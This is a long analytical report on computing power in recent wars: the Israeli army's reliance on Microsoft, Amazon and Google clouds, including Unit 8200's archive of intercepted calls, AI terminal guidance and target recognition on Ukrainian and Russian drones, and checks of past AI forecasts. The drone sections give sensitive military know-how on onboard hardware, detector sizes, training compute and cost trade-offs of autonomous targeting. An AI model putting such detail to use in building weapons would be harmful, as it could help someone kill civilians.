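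It is unclear how much the commercial clouds relieved the overloaded systems. The army considered moving the crashed system to a public cloud, but it says that classified information and attack systems stayed on its own servers. If so, the clouds could have helped those systems only indirectly, by taking over less sensitive work and freeing up army servers.

Amazon and Google could respond quickly because they had prepared before the war. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's public sector and military. They beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, as Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021) reports. Google opened its Israeli data centres in 2022 and Amazon in 2023.

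### How much use grew at Microsoft

The most detailed figures concern Microsoft, which kept selling to the Defence Ministry after losing the Nimbus contract. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, measures the army's use of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, from internal company data. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* draws on leaked records from the ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. TechCentral.ie's *Leaked documents reveal close ties between Microsoft and Israeli military* (2025) adds a storage figure from documents that Drop Site News obtained.

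| Measure | Increase | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use, October 2023 | 7-fold | September 2023 | +972 Magazine |
| AI use, March 2024 | 64-fold | September 2023 | +972 Magazine |
| AI use, March 2024 | nearly 200-fold | just before the 7 October attack | Mednick and colleagues |
| Stored data, average of the war's first six months | 60 per cent | the four months before | +972 Magazine |
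| Stored data, April 2024 | more than 155 per cent | June 2023 | TechCentral.ie |
| Stored data, July 2024 | doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | October 2023 or March 2024 (the wording allows either) | Mednick and colleagues |
| Server use, first two months of the war | almost two-thirds | before the war | Mednick and colleagues |

AI use therefore grew far faster than storage or ordinary computing. The two figures for March 2024 differ by a factor of three, perhaps because they use different baselines or cover different services. A baseline of a few days is also less reliable than a month-long one, because a few quiet days can make later growth look larger.

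Neither figure shows how much hardware the army used, because the sources give no token counts or chip-hours. The starting level was probably low, because the army began buying OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure only in August 2023, two months before the attack. If AI had accounted for a thousandth of the army's computing on Azure before the war, a 200-fold rise would have increased the total by only about a fifth.

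### What the army used the services for

Translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of Azure's AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 accounted for about a quarter. The ministry also bought tools to transcribe speech and analyse documents.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. He used it to search large collections of text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document or passages in which people gave each other directions. The army could compare the results with its own targeting systems to work out a location. His account connects Azure to the choice of targets but does not show that Microsoft's or OpenAI's models chose them.

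The army also kept surveillance data on Amazon's cloud. Three sources who took part in attacks said the army had sometimes drawn supplementary information from this data before airstrikes, some of which killed many civilians. In one case, intelligence staff used it to find out who was in a building that held hundreds of refugees and sick people, and the army called off the strike. Other sources said the data on Amazon's servers was of negligible operational use compared with what the army stored itself.

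About a third of the purchases from Microsoft were for systems cut off from the internet. Microsoft sells versions of its AI tools that customers can run on their own disconnected servers. Where the army used these, it had to supply the computing power itself.

The leaked records do not show what each unit did with GPT-4 or whether it ran on the disconnected systems. +972 also could not establish whether civilian companies had helped develop Lavender, the army's program for listing suspected militants in Gaza.

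The effect on accuracy is also disputed. The army told the Associated Press that AI tools produced targets faster without making them less accurate, and had often reduced civilian casualties, but it published no data that would let outsiders check this. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The army says somebody who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, so translating calls faster also creates more work for Arabic speakers, and more computing power cannot relieve a shortage of them.

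### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

The army's largest known cloud project began before the war. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft's engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area for it in Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with The Guardian. The unit had previously been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and Azure let it store those of millions of people. It had concluded that army servers lacked the storage and computing power for the calls of some 5.3 million Palestinians, as Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* reports.

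By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, according to +972. Up to 8,000 terabytes of this were intercepted calls. The unit that intercepted them had the slogan "a million calls an hour". At that rate, calls averaging three minutes, stored at the file size implied by +972's figures, would fill 8,000 terabytes in about four months. The unit must therefore have recorded fewer calls than that, compressed them more or deleted them regularly.

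An army could own this much storage. Even the 13.6 petabytes that the whole army kept with Microsoft in 2024 would fit on 680 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, or about 2,000 drives with three copies of the data. Transcription would need more expensive equipment. A million three-minute calls an hour contain 50,000 hours of speech. If one AI chip could transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, the army would need 500 chips, which would cost about $25 million at the New Carlisle campus's cost per H100 equivalent.

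These rough estimates leave out staff, software and secure buildings. But they support the claim of a source familiar with the project, who told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Sariel seems to have chosen the cloud for its speed and potential to grow, and other members of the unit said he was especially enthusiastic about it.

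### Microsoft withdraws some services

Microsoft's first review, published in May 2025, found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged giving the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages after the attack, approving some requests and refusing others. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

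The Guardian and +972 published their investigation of the phone archive on 6 August. Within days, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to questions about this.

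Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Defence Ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The investigators had examined Microsoft's business records without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

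In August, the army had said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings, or with the company's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that the withdrawal had already affected signals intelligence. Losing the storage probably did little harm, if any, because the unit had seven weeks between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement to copy its data. Copying 8,000 terabytes in a week requires about 13 gigabytes a second, which is feasible between large data centres. Losing software that Microsoft had tailored to the unit may have mattered more, but there is no public account of how long it took to replace.

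Microsoft continued to serve the rest of the army. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company left the findings unchanged and confirmed that it still supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It also promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts.

The relationship had nevertheless weakened. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after global management reviewed the branch's work with the ministry. That month, The Jerusalem Post cited estimates that defence units had recently moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, reportedly on a smaller scale.

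### Depending on a supplier's terms

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel, but Unit 8200 went ahead anyway. Microsoft eventually acted without a court order, under its own terms of service, after press reports and pressure from employees and investors.

By renting computing power, the army avoided the limits of its own hardware but accepted limits that another organisation could change. Such changes can also favour the customer, as when OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its terms in January 2024. By then the army had been buying GPT-4 through Microsoft for five months. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the army.

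The Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon gives Israel more protection. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the two companies accepted "stringent & unorthodox controls". According to The Jerusalem Post, they are believed to have agreed to terms that make it hard for them to cancel services unilaterally. Their data centres in Israel also reduce the army's exposure to foreign courts. But moving from Microsoft to these companies leaves the army dependent on American suppliers, and on fewer of them.

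The army could keep more control by running commercial software on isolated machines. A planned cloud called Sirius would do this for the army and the Defence Ministry, but by August 2024 no company had signed a contract to build it. In August 2026 the ministry ordered a domestic "sovereign AI platform" for 14.9 million shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. That is about $4 million at the 2024 exchange rate, which would pay for only about 80 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle's costs, even if all of it went to hardware.

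### Was compute the binding constraint?

In late October 2023, computing power probably was the limit, at least for the army's internal systems. Mamram, the army's computing unit, had working software but could not serve all its users, even with its spare servers and an extra data centre. The army could have bought more ordinary servers given several months, but during an invasion the quickest way to get them was to rent them from commercial clouds.

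The growth in AI use is weaker evidence of a hardware shortage, because the clouds also offered AI models and software that the army lacked. Dembinsky called the clouds' AI capabilities their "most important" advantage. Even with more chips of its own, the army could not have run GPT-4 without permission from OpenAI or Microsoft, because OpenAI had not released the model's parameters. One intelligence source recalled superiors asking why the army should develop its own speech recognition when the cloud companies already had it.

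Skilled staff were also scarce. The ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024, or about $530 an hour. Anatoly Kushnir, whose company helps army units move to the cloud, told +972 that the army used to need months or even years to build a new service itself. He has a commercial interest in the move, but the spending on engineers fits his account. The clouds' large stocks of AI chips also attracted the army, though no public figures show how many it needed.

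The army's policy created much of the storage shortage for the phone archive. The army had previously deleted material it considered useless to make room for more, and Unit 8200 had stored only suspects' calls. Once the army decided to keep the calls of a whole population, its servers were far too small. Avi Dadon, who ran the Defence Ministry's purchasing until 2023, told +972 that going back to the army's own servers was "almost impossible" because the army would have to delete data it had collected. He probably overstated how hard it would be to store the data, since a few thousand hard drives could hold it. Replacing the companies' translation, speech and search tools would be harder.

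## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the computers they carry

A drone that has lost its radio link can use only the processor it carries, whereas the Israeli army could rent more servers when it ran out. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that both armies now put small computers on attack drones. These computers steer the drone during the last part of an attack, navigate without satellite signals and, on some drones, choose the target. The neural networks they run can be as small as a few million parameters, and a $249 computer is fast enough to run them.

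### Why the drone needs its own computer

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with powerful noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of the war up to the end of 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. The pilot therefore tends to lose control just before impact.

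A drone with its own computer can lock on to the target from farther away. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, during which the computer has to find the target in each new video frame and correct the course. Onboard guidance also helps where hills or buildings block the radio signal, and where the signal is delayed. Some pilots work with a delay of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

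More computing power on the ground does not help, because the drone would need the same radio link to use it. This applies even to the mobile data centres that the Pentagon wants to place near the fighting. Fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but it adds weight and leaves less room for explosives, as Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the same think tank. According to Army Technology, fibre-optic drones reportedly miss up to 80 per cent of the time, though some of those flights may have found no suitable target.

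### Weight, heat, battery and price

Jetson Orin is a family of small computers that Nvidia sells for robots and smart cameras. The table compares two of them with the H100, using Nvidia's specifications. The speeds are peak rates for calculations with 8-bit numbers and exclude the speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. The Jetson prices are for developer kits, which include a board for connecting the computer to other electronics.

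| | Jetson Orin Nano Super | Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 25 watts | 60 watts | 700 watts |
| Memory | 8 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 102 gigabytes a second | 205 gigabytes a second | 3,350 gigabytes a second |
| Peak operations a second | 33 trillion | 138 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Price at release | $249 | about $2,000 | $34,000 |

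Suppose a quadcopter draws 600 watts in flight and its battery lasts 15 minutes. The Orin Nano would shorten the flight by about 35 seconds. An H100 would cut it to less than seven minutes, even if the chip weighed nothing. The H100 would also give off 700 watts of heat, and its cooler would take up weight that the drone needs for its warhead.

A computer's price matters more in an attack drone than in a data centre because each successful attack destroys the computer. If a $500 drone hits its target 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $249 computer lowers that cost if it raises the hit rate above about 22 per cent. A $2,000 computer would have to raise the hit rate to 75 per cent to break even. Long-range drones cost far more than $500, so a better computer adds proportionally less to their price.

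Ukrainian companies also sell much simpler hardware. The Fourth Law makes a guidance module from a camera and a small computer board for about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. At that price, the module pays for itself if it adds two or three percentage points to the hit rate in the example.

### What a small computer can run

An image detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. YOLOv8n, a small detector that anyone can download, has 3.2 million parameters and needs about 8.7 billion operations to process a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. At 30 frames a second, it needs 0.26 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of the Orin Nano's peak. Software that reached only a tenth of that peak could still handle a dozen such video streams.

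Memory does not limit the detector either. At one byte each, its parameters take up about 3 megabytes, so reading them for every frame uses about a thousandth of the Orin Nano's bandwidth. Storing and reading intermediate results uses more, but still leaves plenty to spare. The detector applies the same parameters at every position in the picture, performing about 2,700 operations per parameter for each frame. A language model performs only two per parameter for each token, so its speed depends heavily on memory.

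The 70-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example needs 35 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, more than four times the Orin Nano's memory. The AGX Orin could hold it but would generate at most six tokens a second. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit on the Orin Nano and generate at most 25 tokens a second. A 20-token answer would take 0.8 seconds, during which a drone at 100 kilometres an hour flies 22 metres. That could be fast enough to choose between two routes, but it is too slow to steer at a moving truck.

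### What the armies had fielded by late 2026

The most common use is final guidance. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, without needing to recognise the object. According to Bondar, a basic version is standard on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. This version follows a moving object that stands out from its background and keeps working if the radio link fails.

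Other software replaces satellite navigation. It locates the drone by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land below with stored satellite images, according to Ukraine's defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. In 2024, operators of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone used against Russian oil refineries, still flew most of the final approach by hand.

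Target recognition, which requires a trained detector, worked from about 1 kilometre away in combat by the end of 2024, up from 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone that recognises targets can also attack without an operator. Russia's V2U probably does, since some of those recovered could not have been steered by radio. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 contained mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment.

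AI guidance spread quickly. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited an Institute for the Study of War assessment that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones got AI guidance in large numbers during 2025, followed in 2026 by drones that strike supply lines up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front. Russia hit Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

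The available figures come from interviews, officials and companies. Euromaidan Press' *FT* describes an order from Auterion, a maker of drone software. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) covers the Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres. The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, belongs to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* gives the official total of hits.

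| Figure | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI-equipped drones ordered in 2024, out of about 2 million produced | CSIS | Purchases, not combat use |
| 33,000 AI strike kits for $50 million | Auterion, in Euromaidan Press | A Pentagon contract |
| More than 10,000 Hornets used in three months, most with AI guidance | An unnamed defence source, in Rozouvan | No published records |
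| Hit rate up from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent | Ukrainian units and companies, in CSIS | Estimates in interviews |
| 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 | Ukraine's defence minister, in Kyiv Post | Drone video of each hit |

The hit rates are the least reliable of these figures. Nobody has published a trial comparing similar drones with and without the software, and some of the people interviewed sell it. It is also unclear whether the estimates count drones that crashed or found no target. The same study puts skilled pilots' success at 30 to 50 per cent without AI, so their gain would be roughly twofold rather than fivefold. The official total cannot be used to check the hit rates because it leaves out misses and does not separate AI-guided drones from the rest.

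Even a doubling of the hit rate would justify a cheap module. Auterion's kits are harder to justify because they cost about $1,500 each, if the contract pays for nothing else. To break even on the $500 drone in the earlier example, a kit would have to raise the hit rate from 15 to 60 per cent.

### Foreign processors in Russian drones

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons. From the entries for drones in January 2026, Bondar picked out 705 parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US companies designed or made 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of all 705 parts.

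These shares show where companies have their headquarters, not where the parts were made or who sold them to Russia. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software. Swiss companies account for more than a fifth of the processors, and many of those are probably simple control chips from STMicroelectronics. Only a few entries are computers designed for neural networks, including Jetson Orins from a V2U and a Shahed-136, and an older Jetson TX2 from a ZALA reconnaissance drone. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) also lists NVIDIA modules in the Molniya and the S-71M, an air-launched missile.

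Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U's foreign parts are mainly Chinese. That is compatible with Bondar's figures, because motors, batteries and circuit boards do not count as AI parts. The V2U's Nvidia module sits on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. Bondar identifies the board as the A603, which fits only the smaller Orin modules, while Militarnyi and Defence Blog call it the A203.

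Russia gets these computers despite sanctions, and the quantities it needs are small. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025. Putting a $249 kit on every drone at that rate would take about 26,000 kits a year and cost $6.6 million. A trade that small is hard to stop when students and robot makers around the world buy the same product. Price may be a bigger obstacle for Russia than supply. The basic Molniya reportedly costs about $300, so the kit would nearly double its price, which may be why the mass-produced version uses a simpler tracker.

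Finding a Jetson in a drone's wreckage does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because the same computer could just as well stabilise video or help with navigation. Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov claims that a Shahed variant with an Orin picks out the most valuable target by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. To establish what the computer did, investigators need the software or other evidence, such as the V2U's lack of a modem.

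### The "LLM Mirage" argument

In January 2026 Gupta and Reddie used drones like these to criticise American AI policy. They use the term "LLM Mirage" (LLM stands for large language model) for the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the compute used to make it. Officials like compute as a measure because they can count chips and license shipments. But a rule based on compute misses weapons that need very little of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

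Gupta and Reddie also argue that the thresholds are politically fragile. The government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so when it loosened the rules in 2025, the debate was about trade and industry rather than evidence of danger. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by what a system can do and what its users intend. Independent testers would measure, for instance, how well a detector finds targets with a damaged sensor or under jamming, and would record the hardware it runs on. Regulators would then set chip limits based on the results.

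Two of the paper's comparisons need correcting. Gupta and Reddie describe the Jetson Orin as roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. That is true of the AGX Orin, but the Orin Nano is 60 times slower than the H200. They also describe the drones' models as about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, but some language models have only half a billion parameters, about 150 times as many as the detector in the example. Neither correction weakens their argument, and the Orin Nano's lower speed strengthens it.

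The training compute supports them too. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* estimates that a system for recognising objects in satellite images needs tens of thousands of labelled images for each type of object. Suppose a developer collects 50,000 images for each of ten types and trains the small detector on all of them 100 times over. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per image as inference, so the total is:

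500,000 × 100 × 3 × 8.7 billion = 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Training the detector takes 77 million times less computation than the executive order's threshold. A single H100 running at a tenth of the speed that Meta got from each of its H100s would finish in about nine hours and cost $18 to rent. Trying 1,000 versions would cost $18,000.

Labelling the images is far more expensive. At one image a minute, it would take 8,300 hours and cost $83,000 at $10 an hour. Project Maven had 400 people labelling images, according to a former official.

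Updates need even less computing. Training the detector for 50 passes through 20,000 new images would take about 11 minutes on the same chip. Collecting the data takes longer. CSIS reports that Ukraine's Zvook network, which detects aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has developed a system that retrains detectors at an airbase or with a unit in the field, using only images from the user's own drones.

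Russia has put autonomous drones into combat despite having little computing capacity. It plans to expand that capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) by 2030, according to Bondar. One exaflop would equal about 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15,000 if Russia counts in the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific computing. Even the larger figure is only about 3 per cent of what Amazon's New Carlisle campus had at the end of 2025.

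Better thresholds would not necessarily have stopped these drones. The executive order was aimed mainly at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, as Gupta and Reddie acknowledge, so it did not fail by its own standard when it missed drones. The American limits on chips for China are a fairer test, since they were meant to slow military modernisation, but the Orin Nano's total processing performance is about 260, far below the main limit of 4,800. For Russia, sanctions already cover such electronics, and the problem is enforcing them. Gupta and Reddie's tests would probably show that a dangerous detector runs on a $249 computer, but they would not make the computer easier to control.

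### What small models do badly

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the drone chose the exact target itself, according to Militarnyi. Ukrainian specialists could examine its software because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found that the detector had been trained to recognise parts of petrol stations, probably including propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks. It killed three civilians. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in an attack by a Russian drone of this kind.

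Recognising a propane tank is a narrow task that a small detector can learn from examples. Avoiding a building requires the drone to judge distances and plan a path, and the detector does neither. A detector that labels people and vehicles also cannot determine whether someone is surrendering or a van is carrying wounded. Larger models that combine images and language may be better at this, but they need more memory and take longer to run. Ordinary obstacle-avoidance software and better sensors might have saved the Molniya without a bigger model.

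Decoys and camouflage fool detectors as well as people, so developers have to keep retraining the detectors against new ones. The software also behaves differently depending on weather, visibility and radio interference, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, concluded that AI still could not fully replace the operator. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

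Ukraine runs short of computing power on the ground, where analysts search reconnaissance video from many drones at once. Its defence ministry found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one general model. CSIS reports that the ministry still uses automatic analysis of recorded video only for the hardest footage, such as blurred or high-altitude images, because it takes so much computing power.

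Running the example detector on 1,000 live feeds at full 4K resolution, which has about 20 times as many pixels as the small picture, would take at least 13 H100s at the speed Meta achieved in training. Larger detectors would need several times as many. Language models that read intercepted messages and combine them with the video would add to the total and would need the kind of hardware the American agencies were short of.

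## Three forecasts of AI progress and their hardware assumptions

Forecasters have used the growth of computing power to predict how capable AI will become, and when. Three such forecasts, from 2020, 2022 and 2025, are now old enough to check. Their hardware figures were mostly close to the actual figures. The larger errors came from assumptions about how algorithms would improve, how companies would use their chips and what a given amount of compute can achieve.

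### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's report estimates the year in which a developer could afford the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

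Nobody knows how much computation that is, so Cotra based six estimates on the human brain and called them biological anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that processes information about as fast as a brain. They differ in how long the model has to act before its performance shows whether a change has improved it. The longer this period, called the horizon, the more computation each training example requires.

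The first four columns below follow Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report. The last column gives the year each anchor becomes affordable in a simplified version of Cotra's calculation.

| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2037 |
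| Genome | Brain-like speed, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2054 |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

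The date depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy twice as much every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with the cost then doubling every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the required compute every two to three years. Transformative AI becomes affordable once the following holds:

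FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 methods

The simplified version uses a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms and an American economy that produces $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3 per cent a year. For the medium-horizon anchor, the three quantities in 2044 are:

- 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, 830 times as much as in 2020
- $430 billion for the largest run, which is the limit of 1 per cent of output
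- an 830-fold gain from algorithms

Their product is about 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra's full model put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. Its median is later than 2044 because the model spreads probability over all the anchors, uses a range of values for each and limits how far algorithms can improve.

Changing only the hardware trend moves the simplified date as follows.

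| FLOP per dollar doubles every | Medium-horizon anchor affordable in about |
|---|---|
| 1.25 years | 2038 |
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 2044 |
| 5 years | 2052 |
| Never | 2066 |

Doubling the rate of hardware improvement would bring the date forward by six years, and halving it would delay the date by about eight. Even if hardware stopped improving, the date would fall within the century, because algorithms would continue to improve and spending would continue to grow.

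### Cotra's inputs against the record

By September 2026 the three trends had run for nearly seven years. The largest known training run was then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would cost about $1.3 billion on H100s rented at $2 an hour.

| | Cotra's assumptions for September 2026 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cost of the largest run | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
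| Compute of the largest run | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | 6-fold | about 1,600-fold, at threefold a year |

The agreement in the first three rows is partly luck, since the true cost of the run is unknown and a newer chip would give more FLOP per dollar. But the hardware and spending assumptions were clearly good, and the assumption about algorithms was far off. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches the same conclusion, putting algorithmic progress at 200 per cent a year, compared with Cotra's assumption of about 30 per cent.

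Cotra's main evidence on algorithms came from image recognition. By 2019, the best methods needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but cannot yet measure progress towards a transformative model. In the simplified calculation, keeping the 16-month figure would have moved the date from 2044 to 2039, and threefold yearly gains would have moved it to 2032.

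Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, according to Astral Codex Ten. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Cotra had warned that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

The true rate is still uncertain. Epoch AI has given a twofold yearly gain as a low estimate and a tenfold yearly gain as a best guess. The simplified calculation gives 2036 with the low estimate and 2027 with the best guess. Changing this input alone moves the date by nine years, a larger shift than the one from doubling the speed of hardware progress.

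In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) shortened her forecast, giving transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. The 2020 model had given about 8 per cent before 2030 and 47 per cent before 2050. Most of the revision came from a change in what Cotra thought a model had to be able to do. She now thought that a model could be transformative by automating AI research, which might then lead quickly to other transformative capabilities, and that short-horizon training might be enough to automate that research.

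She also decided that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. In the simplified calculation, that correction brings the date forward by only about three years. The correction may have been a mistake, at least for customers who rent their chips. The higher starting figure implies that a dollar should have bought 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by September 2026, about nine times what it bought on a rented H100.

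The anchors are harder to test. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the GPT-6 Astra run was equivalent to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 150 times the lifetime anchor, but only about one-seventieth of the short-horizon anchor. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the run would exceed the lifetime anchor. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was too low.

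Astral Codex Ten gives a measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year for effective compute, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold gains from algorithms. If that continued, training runs would reach the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030.

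### OpenAI's trend and three predicted limits

Cotra expected compute to grow steadily for decades, while two researchers at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, thought its recent growth could last only a few more years. They started from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, compared with the sevenfold increase that would have come from doubling every two years, the usual pace for chips.

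Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended this trend to find when it could no longer continue. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and cost about $450 on Google's chips. The trend implied a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. They predicted that the trend would be limited by cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of making many processors work together.

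If the trend continued, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and as much as a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, by October 2024. By June 2026, it would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

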